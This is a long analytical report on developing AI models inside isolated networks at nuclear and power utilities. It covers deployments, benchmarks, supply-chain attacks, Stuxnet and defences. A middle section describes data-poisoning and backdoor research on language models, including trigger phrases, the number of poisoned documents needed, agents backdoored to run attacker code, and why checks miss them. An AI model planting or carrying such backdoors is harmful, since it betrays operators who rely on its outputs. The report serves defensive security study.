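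The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) blocks internet access on its internal work network, so its staff can't use online AI services there. *Development of a Versatile Large Language Model Platform by KAERI* (Jo, Seo et al., 2024) describes how the institute responded by sorting tasks according to the data they need. Employees can use commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for public documents on a separate external network, but must use a smaller model on the internal network for confidential ones. A third service, a chatbot that tells the public about nuclear energy, runs on the open internet. This arrangement lets the institute use a weaker model only where secrecy requires it, but relies on employees to judge correctly which documents are confidential.

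KAERI has also built AtomicGPT by fine-tuning EXAONE 4.0, a language model from the Korean company LG, for nuclear terms and regulations. In *Deploying AtomicGPT for Real Time Meeting Summarization*, Park, Kim and Seo (2026) tested the model, with its weights compressed to four bits each, on an air-gapped Apple M4 Max computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. They compared four ways of updating a summary after each of the 34 speaking turns in a roughly 72-minute public panel discussion on nuclear energy and climate change.

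| Method | What the model read at each update | Average quality (out of 5) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | The whole transcript so far | 4.87 | 60 minutes |
| Segments | A three-line summary of each turn so far | 4.56 | 22 minutes |
| Short running summary | The previous three-line summary and the newest turn | 3.01 | 4 minutes |
| Unlimited running summary | The previous summary, of any length, and the newest turn | 3.15 | 62 minutes |

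Park and colleagues prefer the segment method as the best compromise. The running summaries did badly because the model kept rewriting its own earlier work and could not recover details it had dropped. Letting the summary grow covered more of the discussion, but the result was no more faithful and took as long as rereading everything.

The full-text method looks slow mainly because it summarised the meeting 34 times. Someone who only needs notes after the meeting could run it once over the finished transcript. If processing time grows in proportion to transcript length, that run would take under four minutes. One desktop computer may therefore be enough for ordinary meeting notes, and the long runtimes matter only to people who want a live summary.

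The experiment covered only one meeting, and its scores come from G-Eval, which uses a language model as the grader. There was no cloud model for comparison, so the results can't show how much the air gap reduced quality. The panel was public, so the researchers tested the isolated setup without any of the material it is meant to protect. The model ran behind an air gap, but the paper does not say where KAERI fine-tuned it.

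Park and colleagues write that network-isolation requirements make cloud summaries of meetings unsuitable for nuclear facilities, citing a Korean directive and the US rule and guide. The US rule does not support such a broad claim, because a meeting about public policy performs no safety or security function. The claim is much stronger for a meeting about a fault in a safety system.

### Plant operators' data in a shared cybersecurity model

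KHNP is now also contributing data to shared models. In September 2026 the Korean government chose a group of 32 companies and institutions, led by Naver Cloud, to develop AI for cybersecurity. The group includes KHNP and KEPCO KDN, an IT company for the power sector. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the group will train two models on about 830 terabytes of data from its members, including organisations that run critical infrastructure. The models are a defence model based on HyperCLOVA X and an attack model based on LG's EXAONE.

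Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026) reports that each model will have about 700 billion weights and that the consortium will release both as open source for commercial use. The consortium also plans versions that work on closed networks, and trials in seven sectors, including power.

The location where the consortium will process the operators' data is not public. Neither report gives one, and the members had not yet signed their contract with the ministry. Naver is supplying 4,000 processors, while LG and the government are supplying 256 each. A single training run on that scale normally needs its processors close together with fast access to the data, so the operators will most likely send data, perhaps after removing sensitive details, to a data centre run by Naver or another partner. They could instead process it on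 their own sites and share only the results, but nothing in the reports suggests this.

The type of data matters just as much. Malware samples would reveal little about a nuclear plant, whereas network logs could show which computers it has and how they communicate. The Financial News mentions "key data from national infrastructure" without explaining what that includes. If the models were trained on such logs, anyone could download the finished models and try to extract those details, and isolation at KHNP would not prevent it. Removing computer names and addresses before the data leaves the plant would reduce the danger considerably.

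A good argument for taking part is that one operator sees few attacks, so a model trained only on its own records would have little to learn from. Sharing gives each member examples it could not collect alone. The power company, whose generators rarely fail, has the same shortage of examples, which limits how useful fully isolated development can be.

### Who made each model and where it runs

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) describes another example, from the United States. Hwang and colleagues adapted Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 on one workstation and tested it on an exam for trainee reactor operators. The table compares the adapted model with the other systems.

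| System | Base model | Where it was adapted | Where it runs | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron Enterprise, Diablo Canyon | FERMI search models by Atomic Canyon; summary model not named | Oak Ridge's supercomputer | PG&E's processors at the plant, without cloud access | Wikipedia, books and public NRC documents for training; plant records for searching |
| KHNP platform | HyperCLOVA X by Naver | KHNP's data centre, on a closed network | Same place | Over 40 years of operating data, plus procedures |
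| AtomicGPT, KAERI | EXAONE 4.0 by LG | Not stated | One air-gapped desktop computer in the experiment | Nuclear-domain material for training; a public panel discussion for the test |
| Cybersecurity models | HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE | Not stated; processors from Naver, LG and the government | Planned for seven sectors, including closed networks | About 830 terabytes, some of it from KHNP and KEPCO KDN |
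| Exam model | Gemma 4 by Google | One workstation, with training text from a cloud model | Same workstation, offline | Public exam questions and government handbooks |

KHNP is the only operator reported to have had a language model trained on confidential plant records within its own network. Every operator in the table depends on a base model from another company and inherits any hidden faults in it.

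### What isolation costs in capability

An isolated operator can't send questions to the best closed models, which run on their makers' computers. It usually has to rely on open-weight models, or on a supplier like Naver that will install a private model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The gap is often wider for plants, because the strongest open-weight models are too large for the computers they have.

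The exam study shows how much knowledge of reactors a small model can lack. The US exam tests general reactor physics and engineering with multiple-choice questions, and candidates need 80% to pass. Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on 14 past exams from 2015 to 2021. Before any adaptation, it answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. After fine-tuning, and with handbooks to search, it averaged just under 80% and passed eight. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement.

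The result is encouraging, but one answer in five was wrong. The exam leaves out site-specific rules and emergency procedures, the topics plant staff would most want to ask about. Some test questions were modified versions of training questions, which probably raised the score a little. The study didn't test a closed model on the same exam, so it doesn't show how much better one would have done.

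Hwang and colleagues' pipeline is air-gapped only once the model is running, although they describe all of it that way. They sent 3,578 questions with their correct answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google cloud model, asked it to explain the reasoning, and trained Gemma on the explanations. This did no harm because the questions were public. An operator training a model on confidential emergency procedures would have to either send them to Google or get the explanations from its own engineers or a weaker local model. Isolating the training can therefore make the finished model worse, even when the operator has enough computing power.

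The gap seems to matter much less for finding documents. *An On-premises Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Interrogating Nuclear Safety Documents* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared two setups at KAERI, one using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 on local computers and the other using OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet. The local setup put a relevant document among its top three results for eight of ten questions, and the GPT-4o setup did so for seven. A difference of one question means little, and it may be due to the different search models the two setups used. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Still, the test gives no sign that staying off the cloud made the search worse.

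Evidence from outside the nuclear industry supports this. *chATLAS* (2026) describes a document assistant for ATLAS, a large physics experiment at CERN. It reports that neither larger general search models nor models specialised in public physics papers consistently beat a small model adapted to the experiment's internal documents. The result for the physics models is relevant to Diablo Canyon, where engineers search internal documents with FERMI, which Atomic Canyon trained on public ones. Further training on the plant's own records might help, and PG&E would have good reason to do it on site.

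Whether the gap matters depends on the task. If a search tool returns the original page, an engineer can check the result, so a somewhat weaker model wastes only a few minutes. A model that explains why a safety limit exists needs more knowledge, and its mistakes are harder to spot. A weaker model is probably most harmful in cybersecurity, because attackers can use whichever model they like. The gap hardly affects the power company's generator predictor, because a small language model can easily sort technicians' notes into types of fault.

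The hardware an operator needs depends on the model's size and on whether the operator trains the model or only runs it. At four bits per weight, a model with 31 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits easily on KAERI's desktop computer. A 700-billion-weight model needs about 350 gigabytes, which is too much for that machine but would fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on Diablo Canyon's eight processors. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Hwang and colleagues trained theirs on a workstation by adjusting only a small set of added weights, while the Korean consortium is using more than 4,500 processors. An isolated operator can realistically fine-tune a medium-sized model or train a small search model from scratch, but it will have to get a large base model from someone else.

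Keeping the model up to date is a further expense. Cloud customers get a better model when the provider releases one, but an isolated operator has to bring in the new weights, repeat the fine-tuning and test everything again. The search settings may also need to change. Hwang and colleagues found that splitting the handbooks at section headings worked better before fine-tuning, while fixed-length pieces worked better afterwards. An operator that skips this work for two years to save money will have a two-year-old model, which could easily be a bigger handicap than the one it accepted by leaving the cloud.

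## Poisoned data, models and software brought in as approved files

An attacker can corrupt a base model, a software package or a batch of outside data before the operator downloads it. The attacker then does not need a route into the isolated network, because the operator's staff check the file, approve it and carry it in.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on poisoned training text up to that time. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a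 trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random word fragments. The goal was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers trained 72 models. Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not reliably create the backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

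The researchers also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, which is closer to the training a utility would do. They trained an existing model, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A utility therefore can't rely on its own clean records to offset poisoned data from outside.

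Souly and colleagues note that gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and that more complex ones may need more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic adds in its own account that the attackers' main difficulty is getting any documents into the target dataset, rather than the number they need.

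### What later experiments found

In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and found that 250 documents were too few. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, which made the backdoored agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

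When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of the test requests. About half of all single attempts succeeded. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did as well as an unpoisoned model on standard tests. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs. The figure of 250 therefore seems to hold for simple behaviours but not for backdoors in general. Souly and colleagues had left open whether clean training afterwards would remove a backdoor. In this study, it did not remove the one created by the larger dose.

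It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. They were in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the opposite trend for poison planted in public online discussions, which made models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Both results may be right, because the models in the second study were mostly smaller and were poisoned to have a mild preference rather than a hidden trigger.

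An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall needs far more poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that quality on clean text falls as the poisoned share of the data grows. Ordinary testing is also more likely to reveal this damage.

### Why the attack needs no connection

The attacker does all the tampering before the operator receives the file. Many large public datasets are lists of links to web pages, and whoever controls a page can change what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images this way for about $60.

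The operator's usual checks do little to detect poisoned data. The file's hash matches because the publisher's own copy is poisoned, and a malware scanner finds nothing because the records are only text or numbers. Training on those records teaches the model the harmful behaviour. Ordinary input, such as a phrase in a contractor's maintenance note, can later trigger it. The attack doesn't need to send anything out of the network, because the harm comes from a wrong answer used inside the company.

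Poisoning a public dataset is a poor way to attack one particular utility because the attacker has to guess what the utility will download. Failure records from a generator manufacturer are a better target, but the attacker needs access to the manufacturer's systems or help from an employee to change them.

### What a spot check can find

Suppose the power company has ten years of daily records for 27 generators, or about 100,000 records, and 250 of them are poisoned. Its staff read 1,000 chosen at random. Each has a 0.25% chance of being poisoned, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is about 0.9975^1000, or 8%. This is a fairly good check, since the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned record.

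Now suppose the same 250 records are hidden in a collection of 10 million. A check of 1,000 records misses them all about 97.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff have to read about 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size, which is 1,200 records in the first case and 120,000 in the second. At a minute each, 120,000 records would take one person about a year of full-time work. Finding one poisoned record doesn't remove the other 249, but it gives the company a good reason to reject the whole batch.

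These figures assume that a reader recognises a poisoned record on sight. If only one in ten poisoned records looks suspicious, the check of 1,000 records from the smaller set fails 78% of the time instead of 8%. SL5, a draft security standard for AI laboratories, has a rule for screening outside data, but screening works only on poisoned records that can be recognised.

Some poisoned records contain nothing wrong. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

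They argue that the model could not tell from the poisoned lists alone whether German went with the name or with the task, and that the clean lists supplied the contrast. The number-list version works only if the model that writes the lists and the model trained on them share a base model, but Clarke and colleagues got a similar effect without that condition, using real but obsolete bird names. A company that tests an outside batch by training a trial model on it alone may therefore see nothing wrong, and the backdoor may appear only after the company adds its own clean records.

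For the failure predictor, a targeted check is better than a random one. If the fleet had 40 failures in ten years, staff can compare each one with its repair order in a few days. They can also start from the list of major repairs and look for failures that somebody has relabelled as normal operation. These checks work only on the company's own data, because the company doesn't have other utilities' repair orders.

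### Whether small forecasting models are at risk

These document counts should not be applied to a small model that processes sensor values. Such a model trains on far fewer examples, does not process text, and may use decision trees rather than a neural network. Poisoning it could take more or fewer than 250 records.

Small models can learn backdoors. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that carried a white patch and a false label of 7. At first it misread 10% of other patched digits as 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, it misread 60%. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) tested several kinds of attack on models that forecast series of measurements, and all of them planted backdoors in models trained from scratch.

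Such experiments make assumptions that favor the attacker. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which names power-consumption forecasting as a possible target, gives the attacker full access to the training data. In *BadTime* (2025), the victim sends its data to a training service that the attacker controls, and the attacker later sets off the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or smart meters. *TimeGuard* (2026) calls this control over the inputs unrealistic, because the readings usually come from many separate sources. That objection is weaker for a power plant, where the historian gathers all the readings in one place.

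In-house training rules out the dishonest training service. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the plant's readings, which is much harder than adding a phrase to a maintenance note. A cruder attack, which needs no trigger, is to mislabel failures so that the model ignores rising vibration. But this also causes errors on ordinary data, so a test on records the company has verified itself would probably expose it.

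### Base models that hide a backdoor

The model that reads technicians' notes starts from weights trained by an outside developer. That developer could have planted a backdoor deliberately or introduced one unknowingly by training on poisoned text. Staff can test the model on thousands of notes, but they are unlikely to find the backdoor's trigger by chance.

There is a mathematical limit to what such testing can establish. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about what a customer can detect when a dishonest supplier trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

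The first backdoor can be added to any classifier. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The supplier adds a hidden component that checks the input for a valid digital signature. Someone with the secret key can insert a signature by changing a few details of an input, and so make the model give whatever answer they want. A customer who can only run the model cannot find, with any feasible amount of computing, any input on which its output differs from that of the same model without the backdoor. The most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training.

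The second result is that a backdoor can remain undetectable to a customer who can inspect all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of network, both with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes the same of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. The supplier can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the correct algorithm on the correct data.

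Goldwasser and colleagues show that a clean test report cannot prove a model is safe, so the company has to care about who trained it. They also conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but this is too broad for a utility's purposes. Their stronger proof does not cover large language models, and a customer who examined the weights might notice the signature-checking component of their first construction. They think poisoned data alone probably leaves traces that existing statistical tests can find.

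A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software if it uses the pickle format, as Microsoft's exposed models did. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that new ones were still turning up a year later. Updating the software doesn't always help. Keras, a framework for building neural networks, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but for compatibility it still loads files from older versions in the unsafe way.

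### Two malicious packages from 2026

On 30 April 2026, attackers who had taken over a publisher's account released two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for training models. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the added code collected developers' credentials and published more infected packages. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), confirms that the releases contained code of this type. The power company could easily use this library for its own models. Because both versions came from the genuine account, checking only that the files came from the official publisher would not have caught them.

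The attack on LiteLLM five weeks earlier, which led to the Mercor breach, is better documented. The attackers first compromised Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for security flaws. PyPI is the main public repository for Python software, and its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the Trivy compromise exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used the token to upload versions that ran on installation, gathered credentials and files, and sent them to a remote address. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* records that the malicious versions appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38. In those three hours users downloaded a compromised version more than 40,000 times, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM* (2026).

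Trivy's involvement matters for an isolated operator because the operator's staging area relies on the same kind of scanner. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes researchers who say TeamPCP repeatedly targets security tools to reach sensitive data. A scanner needs frequent updates and wide access to files, so a compromised one would be well placed to approve other malicious files.

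### What isolation still gains

On an isolated training network, both packages would have failed at their main purpose, because they could have collected passwords but would have had no connection over which to send them. The code could still have done other damage, such as deleting data or altering weights, and malware like Stuxnet can spread on the removable drives. Neither package seems to have been designed for that, since most criminals write malware for connected machines.

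The company can lose this advantage in the staging area. The LiteLLM code ran on installation, so an employee who installed the package on a connected machine to try it out would have exposed that machine's credentials. It is safer to download packages in the staging area without installing them, and to install them first on a disconnected test machine that holds no useful credentials.

Isolation also slows everything down, which helps against attacks that other people will soon discover. A company that imported LiteLLM once every three months, at a random time, would have had roughly one chance in 700 of importing it during the three-hour window. If it also held each new package for two weeks, it would have learned of the attack before using the package. A connected company can impose the same delay, but its developers can skip it with one command.

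Security fixes also arrive late, but the delay is usually tolerable on an isolated network because remote attackers can't reach the unpatched flaws. Urgent fixes for flaws that a malicious file could exploit should get a faster route. Waiting is much less useful against poisoned data and backdoored weights, which may circulate for years without anyone noticing.

### Choosing defences for imported files

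The main defences work against different attacks, and most of them are cheap enough to combine.

| Defence | What it can stop | What still gets through | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures and hashes | Changes made after publication | Anything already in the publisher's copy | Minutes per file |
| Model formats that store only numbers | Code that runs when a program loads the model | Backdoors in the weights | Low if the publisher offers one |
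| Records of origin | Files from unknown or banned sources | Poison from a trusted source; false records | Moderate and continuous |
| Rebuilding software from source | Code added only to the finished package | Malicious source code or build tools | High |
| Training from scratch | Backdoors in somebody else's weights | Poisoned data; malicious software | Low for a predictor, prohibitive for a large language model |

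Signatures and number-only formats such as safetensors should be routine because they take almost no effort. Smith and Ingram also advise turning on safe loading wherever a library offers it and testing models in an isolated environment before use. If a model exists only in an unsafe format, staff can convert it on a machine they wipe afterwards.

Records of origin are most useful after something has gone wrong. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the components of an AI system. With such a list, the power company could have found out within minutes whether it had imported the bad versions of PyTorch Lightning. Thapa and colleagues also warn that a compromised component can expose many organisations at once. Ten separately air-gapped utilities would share a weakness if each had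 imported the same backdoored base model.

Rebuilding everything from source is probably too much for a small utility. Few operators employ people who could read the code of a training framework and all its packages. Importing fewer packages and rebuilding only those that run with high privileges makes more sense. Staff should also restrict the installer to the company's internal collection. In 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, and the standard installer downloaded the public copy instead of the real one.

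Training from scratch is the best choice for the part of the predictor that reads sensor values. It needs little computing power, and the company doesn't have to trust a base model. For the maintenance notes, the company could train a simple text classifier on its own labelled examples, if it has enough of them, though the classifier would probably lose some accuracy on unusual wording. Training from scratch isn't an option for a company that wants a chatbot that can discuss the plant's manuals.

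Since some poison will get past every check, the company should also limit what a compromised model can do. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data. For agents, they suggest restricting permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. The generator model only produces a risk score, so the main danger is that it gives a failing machine a low score. Most plants already have simple alarms that go off when vibration or temperature passes a fixed limit. If the company keeps those alarms and runs them independently of the model, a backdoor cannot switch them off.

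## Stuxnet and false sensor readings inside an isolated plant

Fixed-limit alarms protect a generator from a faulty model only if the readings they receive are true. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, fed false readings to both alarm software and plant operators. An antivirus firm in Belarus discovered the worm in 2010, when the earliest known version was more than two years old.

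### How the worm got in

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Engineers use ordinary Windows computers to program the controllers that run the valves and motors. The isolation of these systems is partly an assumption. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, analyzes the earliest version of Stuxnet and describes the target network only as "likely isolated from the Internet".

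Each copy of Stuxnet's later versions kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and these lists are the best evidence of the worm's route. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* uses them to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which the attackers infected between June 2009 and May 2010. A removable drive probably then carried the worm to a computer that engineers never connected to an outside network, though Symantec labels this scenario speculation.

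The control-system specialist Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers went through contractors, whose laptops and USB drives were less well protected than the plant. The contractors would eventually plug these devices into the plant's most critical systems. This explanation fits the infection records well but remains an inference.

The earliest version of Stuxnet spread only in project files for Siemens control software, which engineers carry as part of their job. Someone submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, and according to Langner no antivirus company understood what it was. Scanning every incoming drive would probably not have caught it.

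By September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers worldwide. Langner attributes this spread to contractors who carried the worm to their other clients, some of whose networks may also have been air-gapped. If so, malware can spread between two isolated plants that share a maintenance firm, even when no network connects them.

### What it did to the centrifuges

Stuxnet contained two different attacks, which popular accounts often merge. The earlier one took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure and waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves, raising the pressure. The control-room screens showed normal operation, and the controllers' genuine program kept running on the false readings. Langner (2011) reports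 that Symantec confirmed this replay in its own analysis of the code.

The later attack changed the speed of the rotors, running them at 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which forced them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. This version suspended the genuine program during the attack, so a screen showing rotor speed would have kept displaying the last value from before the attack. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so the frozen value would have looked normal. Many accounts say that this attack, too, replayed recorded readings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

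Stuxnet's intended target is well established because its code searches for equipment labels and a centrifuge layout that match Natanz. The damage is much less certain. McDonald and colleagues call the success of the early version "unclear". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* notes that these centrifuges could fail at a rate of 10% a year anyway, and that output of enriched uranium rose in the winter of 2009–10, which would hide any effect. Langner estimates that the worm delayed Iran's programme by two years. He thinks the attackers wanted a slow rise in breakages that Iranian engineers would blame on their own equipment. Such a slow rise would also make the damage hard to count afterwards.

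Isolation made the Stuxnet attack slow and very expensive. The attackers could not count on a connection to the target, so they had to build every function into the worm beforehand, and by Langner's account they must have tested it on a working copy of the plant's equipment. They also had no way to call it off. Langner therefore seems too harsh in listing the renewed emphasis on air gaps among the responses to Stuxnet that show "a failure to understand how the attack actually worked". But Langner also argues that an attack on an ordinary power plant would need far fewer resources, because such plants use standard equipment from a handful of vendors.

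### What has crossed air gaps since

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed 17 families of malware built over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows computers, and were designed for some form of spying, although at least one could also sabotage equipment. The malware usually infects an online office computer first and copies itself to any USB drive plugged into it. An employee carries the drive to the isolated network and later brings it back with stolen files hidden on it. About half of the families could only send data out, while the others could also bring in new commands.

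The review covers only malware that has been detected. Security companies find much of it through reports their products send back, but isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot, so the true number of families is probably higher.

More cases have come to light since. A group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from European governments' isolated systems on at least three occasions, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. CPO Magazine dates one of the group's attacks, in Belarus, to 2019, but ESET did not link it to the group's later activity until 2024. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler found a North Korean campaign whose malware uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and stolen data back (Park, 2026, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*). The bait was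 an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article, so the target was probably someone interested in North Korea's views rather than a utility.

A case in the Japanese army shows how little skill it can take to get malware across an air gap. Personnel brought their own USB drive to a regional headquarters, against the rules, and the headquarters registered it as official equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on isolated systems, and skipped the virus check required at every use. Nobody detected the malware until February 2025. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports the army's findings that the malware was an old self-copying program that stole nothing and did not spread to other systems. The investigators could not establish where the drive came from.

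Newsweek's earlier *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei and internal army documents, reported malware on six of eight drives. Staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The two accounts differ on whether the malware spread, but in both, an infected drive was in use for most of a year.

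A utility is more likely to encounter ordinary malware than custom tools built by spies. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports the return of a USB worm whose servers police seized in 2019. Check Point Research's *Beyond the Horizon* describes how spies' self-spreading USB malware infected a European hospital in early 2023, probably by accident.

In laboratories, researchers have also leaked data from infected isolated computers through radio, sound and light. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes another such experiment, which used changes in USB power. ESET found no publicly analysed attack that used any of these signals. These signals can leak data only after malware is on the computer, and the malware would normally have to arrive by another route, such as a drive or a laptop. Slow signals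 are also a poor way to steal a model. At 1,000 bits a second, a 16-gigabyte file of weights would take about four years to leak, although a password would take less than a second. A utility should therefore secure its USB drives and maintenance laptops first, and worry about covert signals only if it expects a very capable attacker who wants a small amount of data.

### Why model development adds crossings

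Suppose the power company's control network receives files on physical media four times a year, mostly new firmware. A separate air-gapped training network could easily receive 40 deliveries a year. If one delivery in 1,000 carries malware that gets past the scanner, the chance of at least one infection in ten years is about 4% for the control network and 33% for the training network. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but at any low rate the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of deliveries.

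Most of those deliveries go to computers that control no equipment, so an infection there threatens the data and the model before it threatens a generator. The danger to the plant comes from media that travel between the two networks. If an employee uses the same drive every month to copy new readings from the historian to the training network, the drive makes the kind of round trip that the malware in ESET's review needed.

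A one-way link from the plant to the training network would replace those trips, so nobody would have to plug a drive into the historian. For this purpose, an isolated network with a one-way link may be safer than a strict air gap. The finished model still has to enter the plant, but that might happen only once a year, and staff can bring it on a new disc that holds only the weights and the program that runs them.

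The company can also make the remaining deliveries less useful to a thief by combining small imports into larger ones and never letting a drive leave the training network once it has entered. Malware then cannot use that drive to carry files out. Results should leave on new media, after someone has checked the contents against a list of expected files.

Training servers usually run Linux, so the Windows malware that ESET reviewed would probably not run on them. It could still infect the Windows laptops that engineers use to program controllers, and a malicious Python package or model file may work on either operating system.

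### How false readings would affect the generator model

The following example is hypothetical and applies Stuxnet's design to an AI model, which Stuxnet itself did not target. Suppose a generator with a worn bearing normally vibrates more during the 30 days before it fails. Malware in the controller replaces the rising readings with old, steady ones, and the data historian stores them as genuine. The failure predictor then gives the generator a low risk score and misses the failure, even if its weights are perfect and the company built it on computers that never connected to an outside network. The fixed-limit alarms also miss the failure if they take their readings from the same controller.

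Replayed normal readings do less harm in the training data than they do while the model is in use. The company's 40 past failures give it 1,200 positive records among about 100,000, one for each of the 30 days before each failure. For simplicity, assume that vibration is high on all of those days and on no others. If an attacker had hidden the vibration before ten of the failures, 300 positive records would look normal. The model would still learn from the other 900 that high vibration precedes failure. It would also give every normal-looking machine a failure risk of about 0.3%, which is far too low to raise an alarm.

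The opposite falsification would damage the training more. If false high readings appeared on 9,000 days when the machines were healthy, only about 12% of the high-vibration records would precede a failure, and the model might treat high vibration as mostly harmless. This attack is much harder to hide because crews would keep inspecting healthy machines. An attacker who can corrupt a controller would probably find it easier to wait and falsify the readings when it matters.

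Preparing the training data may expose an attack. Repair orders come from people who opened the machine, so malware in a controller cannot change them. Matching those orders to the sensor history will show staff any failures that the sensors gave no warning of. Most will have innocent causes, such as a sudden fault or a sensor that was offline. If several occur in a row on similar machines, staff should inspect the controllers before discarding the records as noise.

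### Independent sensors, plausibility checks and control of media

An independent sensor is the most direct defence against false readings. It needs its own cable and recorder, because malware on the controller could also falsify readings from a second sensor wired to it. A cheap alternative is to have a technician take measurements with a handheld vibration meter and compare each one with the historian's value for the same minute. Hiding a worn bearing takes weeks of false readings, so a weekly check would probably reveal it with about three weeks of warning left. Weekly checks would almost certainly miss an attack like Stuxnet's changes of rotor speed, the longer of which took 50 minutes, or about 0.1% of a month. Detecting such a brief attack requires a permanent sensor.

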